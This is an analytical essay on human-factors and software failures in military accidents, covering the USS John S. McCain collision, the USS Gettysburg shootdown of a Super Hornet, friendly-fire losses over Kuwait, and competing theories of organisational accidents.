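Separate offices bought and updated the radar, the charts and the steering controls on a ship's bridge. The Navy had no process for designing the bridge as a whole around the people who work in it, as it does for the combat information center. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw shipbuilding programmes, said no particular specification covered bridge design, so shipbuilders had a large say in it.

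Leading experts at the Navy's centre for human factors, the study of how people use equipment, in Dahlgren, Virginia, told Navy reviewers that they had taken no part in specific reviews of the new bridge systems. Their absence is grounds for serious criticism of the people who ran the programme, but it is unclear how much the experts would have caught, because the same interviews showed gaps in their knowledge of modern industrial standards for safety-critical controls.

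Finding some of the problems did not require a specialist. The touchscreens were so crowded that most of the sailors interviewed worked the throttles with a trackball and buttons instead. Eight of the first 12 ships to receive an earlier version of the system immediately reported occasional losses of throttle control when they changed speed quickly, and the Navy took nine months to fix the fault across the fleet. The reviewers contrasted this with the Boeing 777, in which Boeing replaced the mechanical links with electronic ones but deliberately kept conventional controls and made them respond as pilots expected.

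### Faults and workarounds

Crews and technicians worked around the system's faults by disabling parts of it or limiting the data it handled. A former Navy technician told ProPublica that technicians sometimes disabled the touchscreen so that a stray tap could not move the rudder. In 2014 officials found that one component malfunctioned when tracking more than 150 ships, and told sailors to delete some before the total got that high. Too much data from other ships' position broadcasts could also overload the system, and the remedy was to disconnect the feed. Deleting ships and disconnecting the feed both left crews with less information about surrounding traffic in crowded waters, where they needed it most.

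The workarounds also made the faults less visible to anyone who might have fixed them. The Navy has a database for problems with major ship systems, and a Navy official told ProPublica that no report in it mentioned the new bridge system until 2018, the year after the collision.

The McCain was the first ship in the Seventh Fleet, the Navy's force in the western Pacific, to get the touchscreen system. The system began to crash when it combined radar images with the navigation computer. Technicians who came aboard in January 2017 could not reproduce the fault, but warned the captain that the "potential for these types of failures is inherent". In August the system raised 63 alerts, mostly about steering, and the crew cleared most of them quickly. The ship had no technician specially trained on the system, because senior officers had waived that requirement when they were short of people. The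 executive officer said the crew usually dealt with faults by rebooting. The McCain was on its way to Singapore, where programmers were waiting to examine the system, when it hit the tanker.

### Thin manuals and training

The ship's manual for the bridge system was three years out of date. Before installing the system, the Navy gave the ship an assessment of the crew's training needs that left out the enlisted sailors who stand watch at the helm. The U.S. Navy's review compared the McCain's guidance with an order to a submarine about to receive new equipment. The submarine's order listed every qualification that would lapse and how the crew would regain it. The McCain's guidance was long but ambiguous, and it left much to the ship's judgement three months before the work began.

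Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler, who was responsible for training the McCain's helmsmen, had received between 30 minutes and an hour of instruction. He cleared the sailors on loan from USS Antietam for duty without proper training because they were already qualified on their old ship and the McCain needed them. The helmsman on duty during the collision had steered the ship by himself only six times before. He could remember splitting steering and speed between two stations only once or twice.

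### Why the captain chose backup manual mode

Commander Sanchez's preference for backup manual mode was reasonable given what he knew. His crew had been comfortable with it during sea trials after the installation, and the automated mode had produced false alarms for months. He told investigators that he had discussed the system with two other captains in Japan, and that all three thought its automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. "I'm a dinosaur, maybe, but that's why I do it", he said. On the morning of the collision, he ordered the switch to backup manual mode within about a minute of another false alarm.

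The designers intended this mode for battle damage. If an attack destroyed the bridge, sailors elsewhere would have to take over the steering at once, with nobody left on the bridge to agree. The mode therefore dropped the usual need for agreement, which made sense in battle but was risky when the bridge was undamaged. The screens at the helm and lee helm each named the station in control, but only in a small box of green text slightly larger than ordinary type.

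Some people in the Navy could have warned Sanchez of this risk. In its review, the U.S. Navy refers to "known vulnerabilities" that arose when the system changed modes, and acknowledges that nobody had clearly explained them to the crews.

*Machine Failing* uses this episode to argue against a well-known theory of safe organisations, in which the freedom of experienced people to depart from procedure is a strength. Such departures help only if the people making them know what each setting does. The McCain's captain did not know this, and his manual did not explain it.

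### Who was punished

The Navy disciplined people on the ship and in the operational chain of command above it.

| Person or group | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Commander Alfredo Sanchez, captain | Lost his command. The Navy charged him with negligent homicide, hazarding a vessel and dereliction of duty. He pleaded guilty to dereliction in May 2018, received a reprimand and forfeited $6,000 in pay |
| Commander Jesse Sanchez, executive officer (no relation) | Lost his post |
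| Chief Petty Officer Butler | Reprimand and loss of pay. He later pleaded guilty to dereliction at a court-martial and lost a rank, which he said would cost him $200,000 in retirement pay |
| The helmsman | Loss of pay, demotion and probation |
| Senior commanders | Five removed or forced out, four of them admirals |
| Officials and contractors responsible for the bridge system | No known consequences by December 2019 |

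Admiral Phil Davidson led the wider review while he was in charge of the Navy's training and manpower, two of the subjects it covered. He criticised both in his report, and the Navy later promoted him to head all US forces in the Indo-Pacific. Northrop Grumman won the contract to install the improved controls.

### The case against the command

The best argument for blaming the ship's leaders is that similar accidents happened without these touchscreens. The U.S. Navy's review compared the McCain with three other ships that had collided or run aground in the western Pacific that year. On all four, crews broke basic rules of navigation, officers planned badly, and some sailors on watch around the time of the accident were not on the approved list. USS Fitzgerald, which lost seven sailors in its accident, did not have the new bridge system.

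As the McCain entered the strait, several sailors were handing over their posts to go and eat. The helmsman had been a lookout that morning and volunteered to take the wheel for a few minutes so another man could eat. Sanchez was on the bridge. His distrust of the system makes his choice of people harder to defend, because expecting trouble with the steering gave him more reason to put his most experienced sailors at the controls before reaching heavy traffic. He also ordered men who had hardly practised splitting the controls to do it in the middle of that traffic.

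Other destroyers had used the system since 2011 without a major accident. This is limited evidence that a competent crew could manage it, because an accidental transfer of steering on the open sea would do no damage and the crew might never report it.

### The case against the buyers and designers

The Navy's own reviewers found that the choice and layout of the controls, and the use of colour to warn of abnormal conditions, did not match good industrial practice for safety-critical equipment. These faults may help explain why an ordinary order could go so badly wrong, which the captain's choices do not. The reviewers also wrote that the Navy should not modernise such controls at all if it considered thorough testing with users too slow or too expensive.

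The Navy's response suggests that it expected other crews to make the same mistakes. After NAVSEA's engineers examined the system following the collision, the Navy sent instructions to every destroyer. It warned of "inadvertent transfer of control" and acknowledged that the written guidance on dozens of ships had no clear procedure for transferring steering and thrust. It also required captains to split steering and speed between two sailors whenever they used the system, which is what Sanchez had ordered. In autumn 2018 the Navy began requiring captains to certify that their crews could carry out these transfers. The instructions are hard to reconcile with the view that the fault lay in one complacent crew, though they do not prove that the design mattered most, since an organisation may fix a minor cause because it is easy to fix.

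*Machine Failing* goes further and traces the collision to how the Navy bought the system, with too little input from the people who would use it. The missing Dahlgren reviews and the unusable throttle screens support this, though the article offers little direct evidence of whom Northrop Grumman consulted before 2011. The article also wrongly says that the system provided only touchscreen controls for steering, since the helm had a wheel.

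The discipline seems fairest for the captain, who chose when to bring in his best team and when to split the controls, and hardest to justify for Butler. One charge against Butler was that he had failed to "gain a proper understanding" of the navigation system, but the Navy had given him at most an hour's instruction and a manual that left out steps his sailors needed. The *Proceedings* article argued that the Navy had held its operational chain of command to account but not its acquisition system, and that it could hold the acquisition system to account only by changing it.

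### The return to physical throttles

After the review, NAVSEA surveyed crews about their bridges, and they most often asked for physical throttles, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). Galinis called the answers "really eye-opening" and admitted that the Navy had made the controls "just overly complex". He did not say how many sailors had replied. A survey of preferences cannot show that crews make fewer mistakes with levers, though the safety board's reasoning about the throttles suggests that they would.

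In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles on all destroyers with the touchscreen version. It planned the first installation for summer 2020. USS Ramage (DDG-61) was to be the first ship in service to get them, and DDG-128 the first new ship. That December the Navy told ProPublica that it would refit 32 existing destroyers over seven years and simplify their touchscreens as well. That is four or five ships a year, slightly faster than the three or four a year that had received the original system. Galinis expected the throttles to arrive almost as a kit, which should make the work quicker.

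Levers would have made the McCain's separated throttles easier to notice, but they don't address the other mistake on the ship. Steering moved to the wrong station because of the rules for transferring control in backup manual mode, and crews still depend on training, clear procedures and the choice of mode to guard against that.

### Progress by 2025 and 2026

Under the Navy's 2019 timetable, the refit should be almost complete by the end of 2026, but it is unclear how many of the 32 ships have their throttles. DDG-128, now USS Ted Stevens, completed its builder's sea trials only in late September 2025, according to SlashGear's *The US Navy Is Modernizing Its Arleigh Burke Destroyers*. The article's account of the trials covers the ship's engines, radar and weapons but not its throttles.

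The Navy is also changing the software. In May 2025, *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors* (Ell, 2025) described a new steering and propulsion program that the Navy develops itself and first used on aircraft carriers. USS Delbert D. Black was due to be the first destroyer to receive it. The Navy was still supporting both earlier bridge systems, so the class will have three versions until the older two are gone. That prolongs a problem from the McCain, where sailors had arrived from ships with different controls.

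Training for this change looks much better than what the McCain's crew received. Before installation, sailors from the Delbert D. Black practised on a full copy of a destroyer's bridge in Philadelphia, where instructors could simulate faults. A human-factors engineer from Dahlgren was helping to design the software, and the Navy was collecting the crew's comments. *Machine Failing* found no evidence in 2024 that users would have a say in the redesign, and the collection of these comments is some evidence that they do. But Ell's article is the Navy's own publicity about one crew, and these sailors were commenting on software that already existed.

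There is less evidence on fatigue. The U.S. Navy's 2017 review found that sailors were sleeping 28 per cent less than the Navy's standard working week allowed for, and spending 29 per cent more time on watch. Surveys found signs of exhaustion and stress on 21 of the 22 ships based in Japan. In November 2017 the commander of the Navy's surface forces issued a fatigue policy, and ships were moving to watches at the same hours each day. According to the *Proceedings* article, these changes were unlikely to be enough while the Navy still calculated crew sizes for three watch sections instead of four. Unfilled posts at sea had also risen from about 1,500 in 2016 to more than 6,500 in 2017. It is not known whether destroyer crews are better rested in 2026. Finding out would require measuring their hours and sleep again and comparing the results with the 2017 figures.

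## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024 and the losses over Kuwait in 2026

Early on 22 December 2024, while the Navy was still refitting its destroyers after the McCain collision, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18F Super Hornets in the Red Sea. The jets were coming in to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose pilot and weapons officer ejected and survived. The second narrowly missed the other jet. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. Gettysburg carried Aegis, as Vincennes had in 1988. Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships in the area for over a year.

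The Navy released its 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025, with many passages blacked out. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw the investigation. According to Air Force Times, his investigators considered the shootdown entirely avoidable.

### Seven days out of 45

The Truman and its escorts, a carrier strike group, entered the Red Sea on 14 December, and Gettysburg joined them on the 18th. Its captain, Justin Hodges, was responsible for defending the whole group against air and missile attack. But the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reported that a joint exercise planned for ten days was cut to two because the Navy was short of refuelling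 ships on the East Coast. A strike group official told investigators, "We never got the chance to say 'that does not work'".

The group's divided command made this lack of practice more dangerous. Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, explains that the air defence commander on Gettysburg controlled the group's missiles, while a different commander on the Truman controlled the fighters. Both worked under "command by negation", which let them act on their own judgement unless a superior overruled them. This saves time when everyone has the same picture of the sky. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, worked from the redacted report and misdates its release, but his time for the first shot is within a minute of the one in Air Force Times.

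The group launched its first strike on Yemen on the evening of 21 December. Gettysburg had taken no part in the planning, and members of the air wing could not remember anyone from the air defence commander's staff being at the rehearsal. The cruiser's crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the ranges at which fighters and ships were to hand targets over to each other.

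### Faults in IFF and Link 16

An American jet had several ways to show a cruiser that it was friendly. It could answer an encrypted IFF query in Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4. It could also use Link 16, a radio data network on which ships and aircraft share tracks. Each participant regularly broadcasts its own position and identity, so a friendly jet should appear on the ship's screens even if no one queries it. Another network, Cooperative Engagement Capability, combines radar measurements from ships and aircraft.

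Gettysburg had known problems with all three when it deployed. The watch officer's log recorded an average of 11 Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the shootdown. In the last five hours, the crew reset the system five times, about twice the week's average rate. They did not report these failures to the strike group, whose standing orders required working IFF on every ship.

The faults were intermittent. Sometimes old replies stayed on the screen, and sometimes Mode 5 replies did not appear. Several sailors told investigators that IFF trouble was frequent, yet the people on watch during the shootdown did not know that the system was malfunctioning. Such a fault can be worse than a complete breakdown, because a crew that knows its IFF has failed also knows that a missing reply is not evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

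Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, described a further safeguard in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 query before a missile launch and blocks the launch if it receives a friendly reply. Eyer, writing in early 2025, thought that the reply had not gotten through on the Gettysburg, because the ship's command software tended to hold up Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports and reports from the electronic warfare operators, who identify aircraft by their radar emissions. He also wrote that the Navy had delivered this software without telling the crew about the faults.

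If he is right, the separate checks were less separate than they looked, because one piece of faulty software could defeat all three.

Eyer relied on unnamed people with partial knowledge, but the Navy later confirmed some of what he wrote. Investigators listed IFF and Link 16 position reports among the ship's deficiencies, and a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem "was not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet. The claim about electronic warfare reports still depends on Eyer's sources.

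### How two jets became missiles

Times here are in GMT, three hours behind local time. Link 16 failed on Gettysburg at about 18:15, as the strike aircraft were about to launch, and did not return until just after 21:00. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew expected. During the attack, the carrier strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

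Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets in flight to defend the ships against the incoming weapons. Hodges told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to object. The reassignment also meant that aircraft would return at times and in roles that the cruiser's crew had not planned for.

By 21:51 the strike aircraft had landed, but two fighter patrols, the tankers and an E-2D radar plane were still flying. Gettysburg's crew came to believe that every friendly aircraft was back on the carrier, perhaps because someone heard that the strike aircraft had landed and thought this meant every aircraft had. Some radio messages about the returning aircraft also went unacknowledged.

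Then several things went wrong together. The combat information center was changing watches. The crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage because the ship's helicopter was coming in to land, and they restored it only shortly before firing. The E-2D had radar trouble, and the cruiser's IFF was malfunctioning again. According to Eyer, one operator had earlier received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet that the ship later hit, but when the radar picked up the jet again, someone labelled it an incoming missile.

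At 23:23 the crew saw two approaching tracks labeled "unknown" that should have been labeled "friendly". "Unknown" was a defensible label for a contact that had not replied, and was not in itself a reason to shoot. It became one because the crew believed all aircraft had landed. Suppose a ship's IFF misses one friendly aircraft in ten, and ten friendly aircraft and one missile are approaching. The crew should expect two contacts that don't reply, one of them friendly. If they believe no friendly aircraft are flying, they will take both for missiles.

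About a minute later the ship radioed that it was "engaging track GB121 with birds", meaning missiles, and fired in what Hodges believed was self-defence. The leading jet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots. Its crew had refuelled other aircraft and checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. They watched the launch and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone, until the missile turned towards them.

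About 40 seconds after the first shot, Gettysburg fired at the second jet, which was five miles behind the first. The second jet's crew had seen the explosion, and the pilot lit the afterburners. The missile's motor burned out about five seconds before it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

### Almost five minutes without a cease-fire

Aboard the Truman, the group's lawyer was the first person on the admiral's staff to notice that something was badly wrong. What the crew had called a cruise missile was marked with a blue symbol, the colour for a friendly track. Someone then said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit.

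The battle watch captain, who supervised the fight on the admiral's behalf, could have ordered the cruiser to stop but didn't do so for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. TWZ also reported that calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

An immediate order might have prevented the attack on the second jet, but only if it had reached Gettysburg within 40 seconds. Most of the five-minute delay came after both launches, but it still mattered because the cruiser was targeting a third aircraft. The best chance to intervene was probably the radio announcement before the first shot. The announcement identified the target by track number, so anyone not already watching that track would have had to look it up before objecting.

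Investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have prevented the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). Under command by negation, a superior's main job is to overrule mistaken subordinates.

### What the Navy found and what it withheld

Investigators blamed Hodges most. They called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrote that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team in the combat information center could not help him regain awareness. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

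The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up and persisting when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The summary does not mention IFF or Link 16, so someone who read nothing else would think the equipment had played no part. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures had contributed, although the same article lists the IFF malfunction among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown.

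According to the full report, sailors across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". That is convincing for the carrier, whose controllers were in contact with the leading jet, and for the IFF failures, which somebody had hours to report. It is harder to accept for the Gettysburg sailors who had just taken over the watch, because they had only a minute or two between seeing the tracks and firing.

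Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who approved the report, also criticized himself, writing that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency. No senior official made a comparable admission in the published endorsements of the Vincennes investigation.

The Navy redacted names, punishments and many of the conclusions from the report, which was the most heavily redacted of the four it released that day on the Truman's deployment. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times (2025) noted that he had served a standard two-year tour and that the report does not reveal whether the Navy removed him for cause. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had held people accountable, but said, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the Navy divided responsibility between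 the captain, his crew, the admiral's staff and the people who supplied the software. The redactions could hide something important, as the 1988 version of the Vincennes report did when it left out the ship's entry into Iranian waters.

The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. The spending suggests that Navy leaders considered the software a serious problem, regardless of what the summary left out.

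### Gettysburg and Vincennes compared

Both crews believed they were under attack and fired at an aircraft that was no threat, but they had different kinds of information.

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Aegis held the right height and civil code throughout | IFF and Link 16 were unreliable, and radar coverage had been reduced |
| Displays | Height appeared only on small screens, with nothing to show a climb or descent | IFF replies could be old or missing, and the watch did not know it |
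| Expectation | An Iranian air attack over the holiday weekend | More Houthi missiles, and no friendly aircraft left in the air |
| Challenge to the captain | One officer suggested a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand in reply | Investigators found no forceful backup, and calls to cease fire had no effect |
| Official verdict on the captain | Prudent | "Neither reasonable nor prudent" |

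A second look at the display would have exposed the Vincennes crew's false report of a descent, but on Gettysburg it might have shown the same missing reply as the first. Gettysburg's crew needed to check the jets against a different source, for example by asking the carrier which aircraft were still flying.

The displays are harder to compare because the Navy has published much less about what Gettysburg's operators saw. In 1988 the screens showed a correct figure in a way that was hard to interpret. In 2024 the watch needed to know whether the IFF picture was trustworthy, and the screens did not make that clear enough.

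Investigators reached opposite verdicts on the two captains partly because they applied different standards. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information Rogers had and used, much of which was false. Hakimzadeh's team judged Hodges's decision against "the totality of information available" to him. Rogers would have fared worse under that test, and Hodges might have fared better under Fogarty's. The later standard is stricter on captains, but it also gives investigators a reason to ask why available information did not reach the person who needed it.

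### What 36 years of upgrades had changed

TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* reports that Gettysburg was the first cruiser of its class to complete a deep modernisation that included its air defence equipment. It had networks that Vincennes lacked and an encrypted IFF mode that could stop a launch. With everything working, the ship should have recognised both jets well before they came within range.

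These upgrades mostly help a ship recognise its own side. Airliners do not carry Mode 5 or Link 16, so neither would have identified Flight 655. The upgrades also give crews more to depend on. A crew used to Link 16 may well assume, as the Vincennes crew could not have, that a friendly aircraft will be identified on the screen, and then take a missing identification as a sign of an enemy.

Crews had improved less at speaking up than their equipment had improved, despite the team training that the Navy adopted in the 1990s. The Gettysburg investigators wrote that sailors had failed to provide backup "as expected, trained on, and certified", so the crews had been through the training and passed. Eyer claims that someone on the carrier said over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to act on it. He also argues that Gettysburg was certified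 despite a performance that would once have failed, because the Navy had too few cruisers to hold one back. The investigators' findings of poor proficiency are consistent with his argument but do not confirm it.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The Navy took almost a year to publish its account of the Gettysburg shootdown. When another American force lost three jets to friendly fire over Kuwait in 2026, many people offered an explanation within days.

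At about 7 a.m. on 2 March, the third day of the US war with Iran, three Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that the jets "were mistakenly shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses" during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones.

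Central Command had not specified which kind of weapon was responsible. The term "air defenses" covers fighters as well as missile batteries on the ground. Many readers would take it to mean missile batteries, and Kuwait operates Patriot. A Patriot crew had also shot down the Tornado on its way back to a Kuwaiti base in 2003.

The next day, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down the jets. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays the newspaper's account that one pilot fired three missiles soon after several Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* separately cites people familiar with the incident, who said ground fire was no longer the leading theory.

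The physical evidence also suggests air-to-air missiles. Video appeared to show one F-15E spinning down with its tail on fire and both tail fins missing. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested heat-seeking missiles with small warheads, fired from behind. The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, by comparison, killed everyone aboard. TWZ also thought the damage was consistent with air-to-air missiles, though it could not confirm the Wall Street Journal's report.

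On 5 March, two days after these reports, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) stated that "the general consensus" blamed a Patriot missile. The article mentioned the Wall Street Journal's report and conceded that the cause might never become public, but still treated the incident as a warning about AI and asked why Patriot's software would confuse an F-15 with a ballistic missile. If a fighter pilot fired the missiles, Patriot's software did not make that mistake. Even a Patriot shootdown would be evidence about AI, in the sense of a trained model, only if someone could show that such a model had classified the jets. The Patriot software behind the 2003 accidents applied fixed criteria.

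Central Command promised more information, but neither it nor Kuwait appears to have published findings by early December 2026. The phrase "Kuwaiti air defenses" was still in use in June, when the Washington Examiner's *F-15 pilot shot down over Iran was downed in Kuwait month prior* (2026) reported that Iran had later shot down one of the same pilots. The Kuwaiti fighter remains the best-supported explanation, though it depends on anonymous officials and what people could see in videos.

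Even if a Kuwaiti pilot shot down the F-15Es, the cause could still be technical, because fighter pilots rely on radar, an IFF interrogator and often a controller on the ground. Nobody has said publicly whether the F-15Es were transmitting IFF, whether the pilot queried them, or whether a controller told him they were hostile. The remedy depends on the cause. A fault in Patriot's classification would call for new software and better training for battery crews, but those changes would not stop a pilot from firing without a visual check.

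On 4 December 2026 the United States lost another jet to friendly fire, an F-16 near the coast of Oman. The pilot survived. President Trump suggested that day that something might have hit the jet or that it might have had a fault, while Iran's military denied responsibility and suggested American friendly fire (Gordon, *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*, 2026). By the next day Central Command had confirmed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Nine months after the F-15Es were shot down, it had apparently still not named the kind of weapon that hit them.

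## What the cases share: three explanations compared

The cause of the Kuwait losses is still too uncertain to compare them with the older accidents. For six of those accidents, inquiries and later research show what the software did, what people already knew and what changed afterwards.

| Case | What the software did | Did it work as specified? | Did anyone know of the hazard? | Time to decide | Whom the inquiry blamed | What changed |
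|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Showed the right height and code, but not whether the aircraft was climbing | Yes, according to the inquiry | Partly: an engineer had asked for a climb indicator in the 1970s | Under four minutes | Nobody in the Navy; Iran in part | The labelling rule for tracks from Iran; team training in the 1990s |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Looked for the Scud in the wrong place | No | Yes, for two weeks | None: the crew had no target | No individual; GAO found a software fault | New software, a day late |
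| Tornado, 2003 | Classified a descending jet as an anti-radiation missile | Yes: the jet met the criteria | Yes, from tests | About a minute | No individual; the RAF board listed eight factors | A feature requiring an operator's consent to fire |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Tracked a missile that did not exist, then fired automatically | The firing, yes; the cause of the false track is disputed | Partly: crews had seen false missiles | Under a minute | The Army board faulted the tactical director | The same feature; the Air Force took over authority to fire |
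| McCain, 2017 | Let one station take the steering without the other's agreement | Yes | Yes, within the Navy | About three minutes | The Navy: mainly the captain and crew. The NTSB: mainly Navy oversight | Procedures for transferring control; physical throttles |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Showed old IFF replies or none | No | Yes, among the crew | A minute or two | Mainly the captain | Aegis corrections costing over $55 million; 15 training initiatives |

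In every case, somebody knew about all or part of the hazard before the accident. This is only limited evidence of fault, because investigators search for warnings after an accident and nobody counts the warnings that no accident followed. But the organisations did leave these hazards in place, and researchers disagree about why.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The theory rests on two properties of a technology, and *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines both. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see or understand. Tight coupling means that the parts depend closely on one another, so a change in one quickly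 affects the rest. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into an accident that nobody could have foreseen.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre's 2016 report for the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts the accident at Three Mile Island. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve on their line closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown this. Then a relief valve opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck relief valve.

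Perrow thought no organisation could fully manage such a system, because tight coupling requires central authority when trouble spreads too fast for discussion, while complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand the fault. Scott Sagan, who applied the theory to nuclear weapons, added that backup equipment can make matters worse by making the system more complex. *Machine Failing* gives a military example from 1979, when American warning computers reported a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had inserted a training tape just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station. By coincidence, the tape's message numbers began at 002, immediately after the last genuine block, 001.

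The theory predicts that accidents will come from combinations nobody could reasonably have anticipated. It also makes a claim about time. Scharre writes that such accidents "may not be likely but are inevitable over a long enough time horizon". The chance of at least one error in n attempts, each with a chance p of going wrong independently, is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an air defence system misread one friendly sortie in a million, the chance of at least one error would be about 4 per cent in a war of 41,000 sorties, like that of 2003, and about 64 per cent over 25 such wars. But the chance of at least one error grows with use in any system with a steady error rate, even a very simple one, so inevitability in this sense does not set Aegis or Patriot apart.

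Perrow's more distinctive claim is that complex, tightly coupled systems are riskier than others, and the record does not support it well. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that he put nuclear weapons and aircraft in his most dangerous category. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash, while mining, which he rated much lower, has a long history of deaths. Perrow admitted that he might have judged an industry's coupling partly by how often it had accidents. Applying his theory to the military cases would be circular in the same way if the main evidence that Patriot is tightly coupled is that it shot down friendly jets.

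### Organisations that rarely fail

High reliability theory began with organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019) recounts how, in the 1980s and 1990s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few errors, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Such organisations cannot rely on trial and error because they may not survive their first error.

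Karl Weick and colleagues later identified five habits of these organisations. Their members worry about small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to front-line work, prepare to recover from surprises and let experience count for more than rank in a crisis. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the most junior sailor may abort a landing, and at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops the aircraft. The theory predicts that accidents follow lapses in these habits, and that an organisation that maintains the habits can run hazardous equipment safely.

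The main weakness is that the researchers chose organisations with good records and described their habits, without showing that other organisations with the same habits also avoided accidents. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organisation still in business would pass that test.

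Air traffic control and aircraft carriers may also have been easier to run safely than they looked. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which gives them time to correct mistakes. The researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flying in bad weather with little consequence. Leveson and colleagues add that the junior sailor can stop a landing, which is nearly always safe, but cannot order one.

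That last point limits what an air defence crew can learn from a flight deck. If a contact might be a missile, holding fire may be as deadly as shooting, so there is no action that everyone can treat as safe. The Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight shows how much easier safety is without this conflict. Leveson and colleagues report that it had lost no submarine to hull failure in 45 years. But flooding always ruins a submarine's mission, so the programme's engineers seldom had to trade safety against anything else.

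### Consulting users too late

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that both schools start too late because they concentrate on what armed forces do with software after receiving it. His "software development lifecycle theory" goes back to when officials and contractors decided what the software should do.

Ding blames waterfall development and describes three ways it leads to accidents. Developers who seldom meet users build confusing controls and displays. They also miss hazards that users would have recognised. When testing finally exposes a fault, correcting the basic design costs too much, so the armed forces accept the system and leave crews to cope with the fault.

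Ding's theory predicts that investigators will find known problems that someone could have fixed years earlier. The strongest evidence for it would be a known weakness that came from the development process, had not made the system more complex and could not have been fixed by training. Ding also argues that bad development can create the complexity Perrow described, or leave a crew unable to work as La Porte and Roberts recommend. This is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to refute, because evidence for either rival theory can also support his.

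### The explanations against the cases

Dhahran fits normal accident theory worst, because a single known and easily cleared error was enough to cause the failure. Ding's theory explains it better, but high reliability theory explains it at least as well as Ding's. A habit of worrying about small failures would have prompted the Army's project office to work out how long a battery could safely run.

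The Vincennes evidence is more mixed. An unforeseen interaction may have occurred when the computer reassigned the airliner's old track number, but it probably did not cause the last false reports. Organisational lapses are easier to find. The voice circuit was overcrowded, and the captain raised his hand when an officer suggested that the aircraft was commercial.

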